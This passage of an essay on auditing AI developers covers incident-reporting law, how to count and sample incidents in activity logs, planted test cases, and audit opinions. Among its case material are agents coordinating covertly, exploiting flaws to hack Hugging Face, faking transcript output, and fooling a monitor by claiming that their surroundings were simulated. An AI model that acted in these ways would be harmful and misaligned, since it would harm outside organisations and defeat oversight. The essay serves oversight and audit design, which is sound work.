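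According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents left messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible.

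Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

### What developers must report

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. The definition, which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

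- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, but a near miss is not, because it leads to none of the outcomes the definition lists. The Code of Practice adds a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't mention. It includes near misses only as supporting information. According to act legal, a provider that reports a serious incident should include any connected patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses.

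California, New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Of the four kinds listed in the Illinois General Assembly's text, two involve death or bodily injury, either after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

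Only the fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

| | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Harm required | A death or another listed harm | Death, injury or catastrophe, except for some deception |
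| Near misses | Not reportable on their own | Only deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Internal testing | Unsettled for unreleased models | Included, unless the test was designed to provoke the deception |
| Who decides first | The developer | The developer |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI notified the authorities | California officials said it was below the threshold |

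Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents only for models above the compute threshold, and encourages reports about smaller ones. A developer that understates a model's compute could therefore also avoid the duty to report that model's incidents.

### Applying the definitions

An official from California's emergency services office said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply.

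Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether the testing exception excludes that category. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on assigned tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since the exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. They still doubt that the breach was reportable, mainly because it is hard to show that the breach materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

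They also wrote in July that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, more than two weeks after the California hearing, Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts examined contained faked command output. However, Greenblatt (2026), a shorter summary with the same title, says that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Most of the trickery was aimed at the automated scorer.

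The evidence for one part of the legal test therefore changed after officials had given their view. An auditor needs a rule for such changes and can borrow one from accounting. If new information shows that a debt already existed at the end of the year, the company corrects that year's accounts. A developer should likewise reclassify an old event when later evidence shows that it met the test. Whether the report was late is a separate question, which depends on when the developer had enough facts.

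In the EU, it is unclear whether the duty covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (European Commission, 2025) doesn't help, because it was written for high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

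OpenAI notified the EU authorities anyway. A developer may do so out of caution, so the notification doesn't prove that the law required it.

### One incident or 700

The size of the breach depends on what the auditor counts.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Break-ins at Hugging Face | 1 |
| Episodes of unauthorised activity from May to July | at least 4 |
| Outside organisations and account holders affected | at least 5 |
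| Hugging Face servers on which agents ran code | 41 |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 |
| Automated actions that Hugging Face recorded | more than 17,000 |

The four episodes are the agents' first messages and unauthorised internet access in May, their takeover of the package service in late June and early July, the Hugging Face attack, and an attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The five victims are Hugging Face and the holders of four accounts on other services, which OpenAI (2026) described in an update on 28 July.

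Counting by "run" is still ambiguous, because a run can mean one agent's attempt at one task or a batch of agents that OpenAI launched together. The attack involved about 700 runs in the first sense and far fewer in the second.

The choice can decide whether an event is reportable. The states' catastrophe threshold applies to harm from a "single incident", but the Illinois definitions don't specify what counts as one. Suppose a similar series of attacks caused $1.2 billion in damage over four episodes of $300 million each. The attacks would exceed the $1 billion threshold only if they were counted as one incident.

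Two sensible rules for grouping events give different results here. The first groups events if a later one used something an earlier one produced. The agents that attacked OpenAI's systems on 19 July used key material left over from the earlier activity, so under this rule the two attacks are one incident. The second groups only events that contributed to the same harm. According to OpenAI, the attacks on its own infrastructure did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach, so under this rule they are a separate incident from the breach.

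US employers follow simple rules for a similar problem when they log workplace injuries. Each injured worker is a separate case, so an explosion that hurts ten people takes up ten lines. If a worker has the same type of injury to the same part of the body again, it is a new case only if the earlier injury had healed completely. Two inspectors who apply these rules to the same facts should get the same count, whether or not they agree with the rules.

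### Why a sample cannot choose the unit

Suppose OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, a made-up figure consistent with the "tens of thousands" that Wijk and colleagues report. An auditor draws 60 agents at random and finds that two of them took part in the attack. Multiplying two by 20,000/60 gives an estimate of 667 attacking agents, close to the true 700. But the sample can't show whether those agents make up one incident or 667.

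To estimate the number of incidents, the auditor also has to know how many agents took part in each one:

estimated incidents = (N / n) × (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + …)

N is the number of agents, n is the number in the sample, and each m is the number of agents in a sampled agent's incident. If both agents belonged to one attack by 700 agents, the estimate is 333 × (1/700 + 1/700), or about 0.95 incidents. If each acted alone, the estimate is 667. Without a grouping rule, the auditor can't determine m and so can't use the formula.

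Even with a rule, a sample of agents is much more likely to catch an incident that involved many agents than one that involved few. The 60 draws have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the 700 attackers. If an incident involved only one agent, the chance of drawing that agent is 0.3 percent, although a single agent could do serious harm.

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by keeping two linked lists. The first would have a row for each agent's involvement in an event, with the time, the victim and the means the agent used. The second would group those rows into incidents under a written rule. An auditor who preferred a different rule could then regroup the rows without investigating everything again.

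### Proposals for wider reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, recommends that developers also have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had carried out the plans and share the lessons across the industry. GovAI also suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports.

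It also proposes specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways of attributing actions to particular agents, both of which would directly help an auditor. Incomplete data and unreliable attribution were both problems in the Hugging Face case. Wijk and colleagues note that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the package service.

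A second case shows why harm is a poor trigger for reporting. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts in two months, mostly unnoticed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied, if any. Outside researchers found the activity. OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before the company said anything publicly, and a wider reporting duty could have shortened that delay.

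Wider reporting duties face reasonable objections. California's emergency services office says the state's law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Reports of near misses could also overwhelm the officials who have to read them. If 1 percent of 20,000 agents in a hacking test did something that could have caused harm, the test would produce 200 reports if the developer filed one for each agent, or a single report if it grouped them.

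A reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for problems. If a risk assessment can trigger a duty to report but the law sets no minimum standard for it, a company can avoid reports by doing a weaker assessment. Arnold and Llerena, who favour wider reporting, accept this and propose minimum requirements for such assessments. They would also let companies report less urgent events periodically, and in some cases combine and anonymise those reports. Wijk and colleagues admit they worried, while writing their findings, about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators.

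Most of these objections concern what a developer must send to the government, and they are weaker against a broad internal register. A developer could record near misses under a fixed rule, report the serious incidents quickly and summarise the rest every few months. Officials would have fewer reports to read, and an auditor could still check whether the developer had classified events correctly.

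### Wrong entries and missing entries

An auditor can test whether the entries in a register are correct by drawing an ordinary random sample and checking each entry's date, victims, number of agents and severity against the underlying logs. For a register of 400 entries, a random sample of 55 with no errors would rule out an error rate of 5 percent or more at 95 percent confidence. Because one wrongly classified reportable incident is material, the auditor should also read every entry that comes close to meeting the legal definition.

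On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. If a developer recorded such an alert as routine test activity, an auditor who read the logs behind it could challenge that description.

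To find incidents missing from the incident records, the auditor has to sample from another source, such as the activity log. Labour inspectors and hospital researchers have done this for decades with other kinds of self-reported harm.

### Injury logs at US workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, used to audit employers' injury logs every year. It drew a representative sample of about 250 worksites from roughly 130,000 in high-hazard industries. At each site, inspectors sampled employees, read records such as their medical and compensation files, and worked out which injuries the log should contain. Because they started from the employees rather than the log, they could find injuries that the employer had left out.

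GAO reviewed these audits in 2009 and found that they might be inadequate. OSHA did not always require inspectors to interview workers, although workers were the only source of information that did not come from the employer. The audits took place about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners GAO surveyed said they had been pressured to give workers insufficient treatment so that an injury would not have to go in the log.

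OSHA then ran a special inspection programme from 2009 to 2012. Fagan and Hodgson (2017), in *Under-recording of Work-related Injuries and Illnesses*, report that inspectors found record-keeping violations at close to half of the sites. One violation could involve a single entry, so this figure doesn't measure the share of injuries that went unrecorded. It also may not hold for all employers, because OSHA did not choose the sites to represent them.

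Rosenman and colleagues (2006) came closer to measuring a miss rate when they compared the injuries that Michigan employers had reported to the national survey with workers' compensation claims and other state and federal records. The survey had missed 61 percent of the cases, or up to 68 percent after the researchers estimated how many were absent from all the sources. Some of that gap may come from differences in what each source counts as a work injury.

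OSHA audited only about one in 520 high-hazard worksites a year, but there are so few frontier developers that an AI regulator could audit all of them. It should audit them soon after the period it is checking, while the logs still exist and the staff who saw the events still work there.

### Hospital reports and patient charts

Hospitals ask their staff to report events that harm patients. For a 2012 report on how well this works, the inspector general of the US health department started from a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Doctors reviewed the patients' charts for harm, and the inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained the events the doctors had found. The systems contained an estimated 14 percent of them.

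The main reason events went unreported was that staff did not think they were reportable, rather than concealment. Hospital administrators gave this reason for 62 percent of all the events, and said another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. An AI developer's staff could easily fail to recognize a reportable event, because the definitions they work with are newer and less settled.

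Other researchers have used the Global Trigger Tool. Trained reviewers search a random sample of charts for clues, such as an order for an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. If they find one, they read further to check whether the patient was harmed, and a doctor confirms the result. Classen and colleagues (2011) tested this on 795 charts from three US hospitals. Together, the methods they compared found 393 events. Of these, the trigger tool found 354, an automated screen of hospital discharge data found 35, and the staff's voluntary reports contained 4.

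The miss rates vary with the hospital and the definition of harm, so an auditor can't apply them directly to AI. They do show that a short register is weak evidence that few incidents occurred. If a developer's register contained 12 incidents and captured 14 percent of the total, as the hospital systems did, the true number would be about 86.

Charts also miss some incidents. Sari and colleagues (2007) reviewed the charts for 1,006 admissions to a British hospital and compared them with the hospital's incident reports. Together the two sources contained 324 incidents, in 230 admissions. The charts had 303 of them, and the reports had 54, including 21 that were missing from the charts. An auditor who searches a sample of AI activity logs should therefore also look up the incidents in the developer's register that fall within the sample, to see whether the search missed any.

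## Searching activity logs for unreported incidents

The hospital researchers could learn a lot from about a thousand charts because harm was common. In the British study, almost one admission in four involved an incident. Serious incidents are much rarer in an AI developer's activity logs, so an auditor who read a thousand entries at random would probably find none. Figures that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2026 indicate how rare they can be.

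### Anthropic's searches

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, the company had found three incidents, involving six runs.

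In all six runs, Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

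The earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic noticed. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews after the tests on only a sample of transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a run.

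The July search, which relied on AI agents, also missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's machine in January and read one person's personal information, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed for about seven months.

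Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) that Claude then reviewed. In September, Anthropic reported that the search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

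Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact, though some involved US government websites.

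One of them was a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and sent to the Philadelphia police during an automated test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police said the tip was dated 18 July and was marked as spam, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

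The September and October reports are consistent, because the September result covered only severe cases. An auditor should set the severity threshold before starting a search, as with the rule for counting compute.

The auditor should also ask which transcripts a search covered. In a letter of 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later.

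### What a random sample would have found

Suppose an auditor had drawn a random share f of the 141,006 runs and recognised every bad run in the sample. The chance of drawing at least one of the six is about

1 − (1 − f)^6

The chance of finding all three incidents is much lower, because two of them involved only one run each.

| Share of runs drawn | Runs to read | Chance of finding at least one incident | Chance of finding all three |
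|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | almost zero |
| 10% | 14,100 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39% | 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 97.5% | 137,500 | almost 100% | 95% |

Reading 55,400 transcripts at half an hour each would take one person about 14 years of full-time work. The factor-of-3 rule from discovery sampling would give a larger sample, about 70,500, because it does not adjust for the share of the population already sampled.

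The four incidents in the larger search involved seven runs. An auditor would need to sample about 35 percent of the 481 million transcripts, or 167 million, to have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of the seven. If each incident had involved only one run, the auditor would need 53 percent. As with the compute threshold, the sample has to grow with the population, so a log ten times as long with the same number of bad transcripts requires a sample ten times as large.

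### Sampling what the screen passed

Software can check every transcript, so the auditor can sample the ones it didn't flag. In Anthropic's larger search, the first stage left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 of these at random and finds no problems. At 95 percent confidence, up to 0.1 percent of the unflagged transcripts, or about 470,000, could still have one. To lower that limit to 100 transcripts, the auditor would have to read about 14 million and find no problems in any of them.

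The 3,000 sampled transcripts are still worth reading, because they can expose a screen that is failing badly. A search for web addresses, for example, might miss attacks on machines inside the developer's own network. If one unflagged transcript in 1,000 contained such an attack, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If exactly one turned up in the sample, the best estimate for the whole unflagged set would be 157,000.

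The auditor should also sample the 9.2 million transcripts sent to Claude for review, excluding those it identified as incidents. If a sample of 3,000 from this group contained no missed incidents, the auditor could estimate that at most about 9,200 transcripts in the group contain one. This limit is about 50 times lower for the same amount of reading, and missed incidents are probably more common in this group.

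A cheap first stage makes the search affordable. If a review by Claude cost 50 cents per transcript, reviewing 9.2 million would cost $4.6 million and reviewing all 481 million would cost about $240 million. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that finding its own incidents is expensive for a company, which gives developers another reason not to look. A regulator could counter this by requiring a search.

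### Drawing more from risky groups

An auditor can find far more incidents by concentrating on risky activity. Suppose the auditor has time to read 10,000 transcripts. If the auditor chose them at random from all 481 million, only about three would come from the hacking tests in Anthropic's first search, and the chance of drawing at least one of the six bad runs would be about one in 8,000. If all 10,000 came from those tests, the chance would be 36 percent.

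Some groups are even riskier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. An auditor who drew 11 of those runs at random would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the nine.

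If different groups have different sampling rates, the auditor has to scale up the results of each group separately:

estimated bad transcripts = N₁ × k₁/n₁ + N₂ × k₂/n₂ + …

The estimated number of bad transcripts in a group is N × k/n, where N is the number of transcripts in the group, n is the number drawn and k is the number found to be bad. If the auditor draws 10,000 of 200,000 risky transcripts and finds two bad ones, the estimate for that group is 40. If the auditor draws 5,000 of the 480 million other transcripts and finds no bad ones, the estimate is zero, but up to about 290,000 could still be bad.

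Anthropic used this kind of weighting when it sampled Mythos 5's training episodes from different families of tasks to measure how often the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. About 0.025 percent of training episodes contained such an act, so an auditor sampling from all of them would need about 12,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Among certain computer and website tasks early in training, the rate was 0.65 percent, and about 460 draws would be enough.

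The groups, however, have to reflect what could have happened, not just what the developer intended. Anthropic believed that the tests in its four incidents had no internet access, so an auditor who relied on that description might have put them in a low-risk group. The false homicide tip also came from a test unrelated to hacking. It makes sense, then, to reserve part of the sample for activity that looks safe, and to use network records to decide which runs had internet access.

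Once the auditor finds an incident, they should switch from random sampling to a full search of everything that shares its cause. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and four of the seven runs were attempts at the same exercise.

### Planting known cases

An auditor can measure how many incidents a screen misses by adding known cases to the log and counting how many the screen finds. The share of real incidents that a screen catches is its sensitivity. A screen with 95 percent sensitivity gives each incident the same chance of discovery as reading a random 95 percent of all transcripts, with far less work.

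If the screen finds all n planted cases, the lower limit for its sensitivity at 95 percent confidence is

0.05^(1/n)

In a similar test, Anthropic's larger search found all four known incidents again. With four incidents, the lower limit on the share the search catches is 47 percent. A search that caught 47 percent of incidents and found four would typically have missed another four or five.

Even the 47 percent figure holds only if the four incidents are typical of those the search was meant to find. They may well have been easier to find, because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search and all four arose from similar mistakes in the same partner's tests.

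The screen would have to find 29 out of 29 planted cases to support a sensitivity of at least 90 percent, and 59 out of 59 to support at least 95 percent. Even a screen that sensitive can miss something if the log contains many incidents. With 20 incidents and a 95 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all 20 is about 36 percent.

Realistic cases may be easier to obtain than one would expect. Anthropic later recreated parts of its incidents in a simulated setting, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. An auditor could plant those transcripts, about 123 in all. If a screen found every one, its sensitivity to incidents of that kind would be at least 97.6 percent. But the auditor would still know little about its sensitivity to other kinds, such as a false police tip, and would therefore need a varied collection, including cases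 that don't resemble any known incident.

The people running the search shouldn't know which cases are planted, and the cases shouldn't have giveaways such as unusual file names. The auditor can hash the list of planted cases beforehand, so nobody can later pass off a real incident as a planted one.

The planted cases should also go through the whole process, including any human review. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. If the first stage, the second stage and the human reviewers each catch 90 percent of the incidents that reach them, the whole process catches only 73 percent.

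### Comparing two searches

Capture–recapture estimates the number of incidents that nobody found. Biologists use it to count fish: they mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. For incidents, the auditor compares two separate searches of the same logs:

estimated total = incidents in search A × incidents in search B / incidents in both

Suppose the developer finds 20 incidents and the auditor finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The auditor found 12 of the developer's 20, or 60 percent. If the auditor also found 60 percent of all incidents, the total is 15/0.6, or 25. Together they found 23 different incidents, so about two are still missing.

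In the British hospital study, the charts and the staff reports had 33 incidents in common, so the formula gives a total of 303 × 54 / 33, or about 496 incidents, of which about 172 were in neither source.

The method assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that an incident found by the first is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both searches usually find the obvious incidents and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. If the invented example included another 25 incidents that neither search could detect, the searches would still find 20 and 15, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 25, although the true total would be 50.

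Anthropic knew of four incidents and its larger search found only the same four, so the formula would give a reassuring total of four. But the two searches were far from independent, because the company designed the second after seeing the first one's results, and Claude did much of the reviewing.

Outside reports might be a better second list. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki as the Nightingale Collective. They had no access to OpenAI's logs, so the results of the company's own search could not have influenced them. But outsiders mostly see what happens in public. At least two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing, so a list of complaints from victims would have left them out. If the two lists share no incidents, the formula divides by zero and gives no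 estimate.

The auditor also has to group events the same way on both lists. If the developer records four attacks on one company as one incident and the auditor records them as four, the overlap between the lists depends on how the auditor matches the entries.

### The developer's own model as the screen

Only an AI model could read 9.2 million transcripts in a reasonable time, and a developer will probably use its own model. Anthropic tested whether several of its monitoring tools would have caught the first three incidents. The table gives the share of each model's actions or turns that the tools flagged or would have blocked.

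| Tool | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that also reads the model's reasoning | about 1% | incident flagged, no percentage given | about 50% |
| Same monitor without the reasoning | about 50% | incident probably missed | – |
| Filter that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Filters that stop users from hacking | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |

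The monitor, which used Claude Opus 4.8, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated as true Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions. Removing the research model's reasoning would have been a mistake, though, because the monitor caught that model's incident only after the model had written about the harm it had caused.

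An auditor could run both versions of the monitor and investigate any transcript that either one flags. The anti-hacking filters would have caught all three incidents, but they also flag ordinary work in hacking tests, so they are too sensitive for searching those tests.

The same kind of reasoning could mislead the monitor every time. It would be safer to add a model from another developer, preferably one trained on different data, and have people read a random sample of the transcripts that both models cleared. The auditor should also write the search instructions, because a developer that wanted a clean result could tell its model to ignore certain kinds of behaviour.

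### Deleted logs and private conversations

A search can cover only transcripts that still exist. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 180 days, the one from January would have been gone when the company looked for it in August. A developer should therefore keep its logs for longer than incidents are likely to go unnoticed, which on this evidence means well over seven months.

The auditor needs a list of runs from another source, such as the scheduler or billing records, to find out whether any transcripts are missing. Suppose this list contains 486 million runs but the developer has only 481 million transcripts. About 1 percent are missing, so a random sample of 3,000 runs would include about 30 without a transcript. Under ISA 530, the auditor would have to treat all 30 as bad unless another check could clear them. The developer could not then show that the rate of bad runs was below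 0.1 percent, even if the transcripts were missing for an innocent reason.

Some of the records may belong to other organisations. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos 5 and reported the incident itself, so an auditor would need its transcripts as well as Anthropic's. Network logs are also useful because they can show a connection that a transcript omits or misrepresents. Some of OpenAI's agents, for example, had faked command output in their transcripts. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from Anthropic's tests and who was responsible for reviewing them, and said the company had not answered.

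The 481 million transcripts came largely from Anthropic's own tests and training, but an incident could also happen while a customer is using a model. If incidents were as common in customers' conversations as in the first set of hacking tests, about one in 23,500, an auditor who read 3,000 random conversations would have an 88 percent chance of finding none. Incidents are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so thousands of people would lose some privacy for very little evidence.

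The developer could instead run the screen inside its own systems and give the auditor only the flagged conversations, with names removed. For the sample of unflagged conversations, the auditor might see only the model's actions, such as commands run and websites contacted. These actions would reveal an unexpected connection to another company's server, but the false homicide tip would look like any other form submission. An auditor can avoid this trade-off by planting invented conversations to measure how often the screen misses such a tip, without reading anything a customer wrote.

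## Stating a conclusion and acting on it

Once the checks are finished, the auditor has to tell the regulator what they support. In the running example, the developer declared 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the auditor checked 79 of the 37.6 million chip-hours that the developer attributed to other uses. If every false label hides work on the model at 40 percent utilisation, the possible results look like this:

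| False labels in 79 draws | Best estimate of the total (10^24 FLOP) | Conclusion at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | Below the EU threshold |
| 1 | 8.7 | None |
| 3 | 10.0 | None |
| 6 | 12.1 | None |
| 7 | 12.7 | Above the EU threshold |

If the sample contains one to six false labels, the auditor can neither confirm the declaration nor show that the model is above the threshold. If the model were exactly at the threshold, the sample would contain six or more false labels about 8 percent of the time, and seven or more only about 3 percent.

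ISA 530 requires the auditor to count an hour as wrong if its logs are missing. That makes sense when the auditor is deciding whether to accept the declaration. But seven lost logs are poor evidence that the model is above the threshold, so to conclude that it is, the auditor should count only hours that the evidence ties to the model.

The developer may offer to correct the one false label and ask the auditor to disregard it. That would fix one chip-hour, while the projection covers about 476,000. ISA 530 lets an auditor leave an error out of the projection only in extremely rare cases, when further work has made the auditor highly certain that the error is not typical. A clock fault on a single rack might qualify if the auditor had checked every record from that rack and similar clocks elsewhere.

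More draws can settle an inconclusive result if the auditor planned for them, as in the sequential test, but they can't resolve doubts about the number of chips or about whether the check detects a false label.

### Four kinds of opinion

Financial auditors choose which opinion to give by asking whether a problem is material and whether it is pervasive. A pervasive problem affects a large part of the accounts or is fundamental to understanding them.

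| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Possible compute case |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material misstatement | The sample is clean and outsiders have confirmed the chip count |
| Qualified | There is a material error or gap in the evidence, but it is confined | The records support the total except for one rented cluster |
| Adverse | The evidence shows errors that are material and pervasive | Unrecorded jobs take the model to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
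| Disclaimer (a refusal to give an opinion) | The evidence is insufficient, and the possible errors are material and pervasive | Nobody outside the company can confirm how many chips it had |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are sound "except for" a specific problem. Investors can often work with that, but a regulator needs to know whether the exception could take the model over the threshold. Suppose the auditor couldn't examine a cloud account that supplied at most 500,000 chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, the account could have supplied at most 0.71 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor could assume that all of it went into the model and draw 123 hours instead of 79 to rule out the remaining compute needed to cross the threshold. If the sample were clean, the opinion on the exact total would be qualified, but the auditor could still conclude that the model was below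 the threshold. If the account could have supplied two million hours, no sample from the other records would be enough to support that conclusion.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and cites the international and US standards on modified opinions. Under those standards, however, a refusal normally leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or the auditor's withdrawal, because an adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are wrong. A regulator could add a rule of adverse inference by treating a model as above the threshold until the developer provides the records.

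### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000, the general standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, for example "in our opinion, the total is fairly stated". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error.

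The standard doesn't attach a percentage to either level. After 20 clean draws in the running example, the auditor could truthfully say that nothing had come to light, but a developer that had hidden just enough computation would have had a 47 percent chance of passing. A regulator should therefore ask for the sample size and the risk limit as well as the wording.

The level of assurance also depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, say that internal auditors without access to technical records should offer only limited assurance. Once an engagement has begun, however, ISAE 3000 doesn't allow a switch from reasonable to limited assurance because evidence is lacking. Otherwise a developer could withhold records and receive a limited-assurance report instead of a disclaimer.

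Neither level can make up for a population that nobody can verify. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a developer with something to hide would use chips missing from its inventory. The overall risk of accepting its false declaration is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24 percent. Examining all 37.6 million listed hours would reduce that risk only to 20 percent. The auditor can give reasonable assurance about the listed chips, but should state in the conclusion that it covers only those chips.

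### Two model conclusions

For the compute declaration, an auditor might write:

> In our opinion, the developer used less than 10^25 FLOP, counted under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, to train Model A on the 20,000 chips listed in the appendix. We confirmed that these chips exist. We searched sellers' and cloud providers' records for others and found none, but those records may be incomplete. We tested the declared training run separately and found no understatement. After the developer had committed to its records, we drew 400 chip-hours at random from the 37.58 million it attributed to other uses. We found none used for Model A. If hidden work on these chips had brought the model's total to 10^25 FLOP, we would have had at most a 5 percent chance of finding none. This assumes that our checks expose at least half of all false labels and that hidden work ran no faster than the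 chips' 16-bit peak speed.

The sample is larger because of two cautious assumptions. The first is that the hidden work ran at peak speed, so it would fill only 1.5 percent of the remaining hours. The second is that the check misses half of the false labels, so it would expose only 0.75 percent of those hours as falsely labeled.

The incident register calls for a weaker conclusion, because a single omission is material:

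> We searched for critical safety incidents missing from the developer's register for 2028. We matched its 480 million transcripts to the scheduler's list of runs and found no gaps. We found all 59 cases we had planted, which supports a detection rate of at least 95 percent for incidents like them. We also read 3,000 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the register omits a reportable incident. We give no opinion that it is complete. We may have missed incidents unlike the planted cases, and the random sample could rule out only a rate above about one transcript in 1,000.

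Financial audit reports don't normally give sample sizes or error probabilities. A regulator should require both in audits of AI developers, since the conclusion is hard to interpret without them and disclosing them reveals little about the model.

### The Illinois audit mandate

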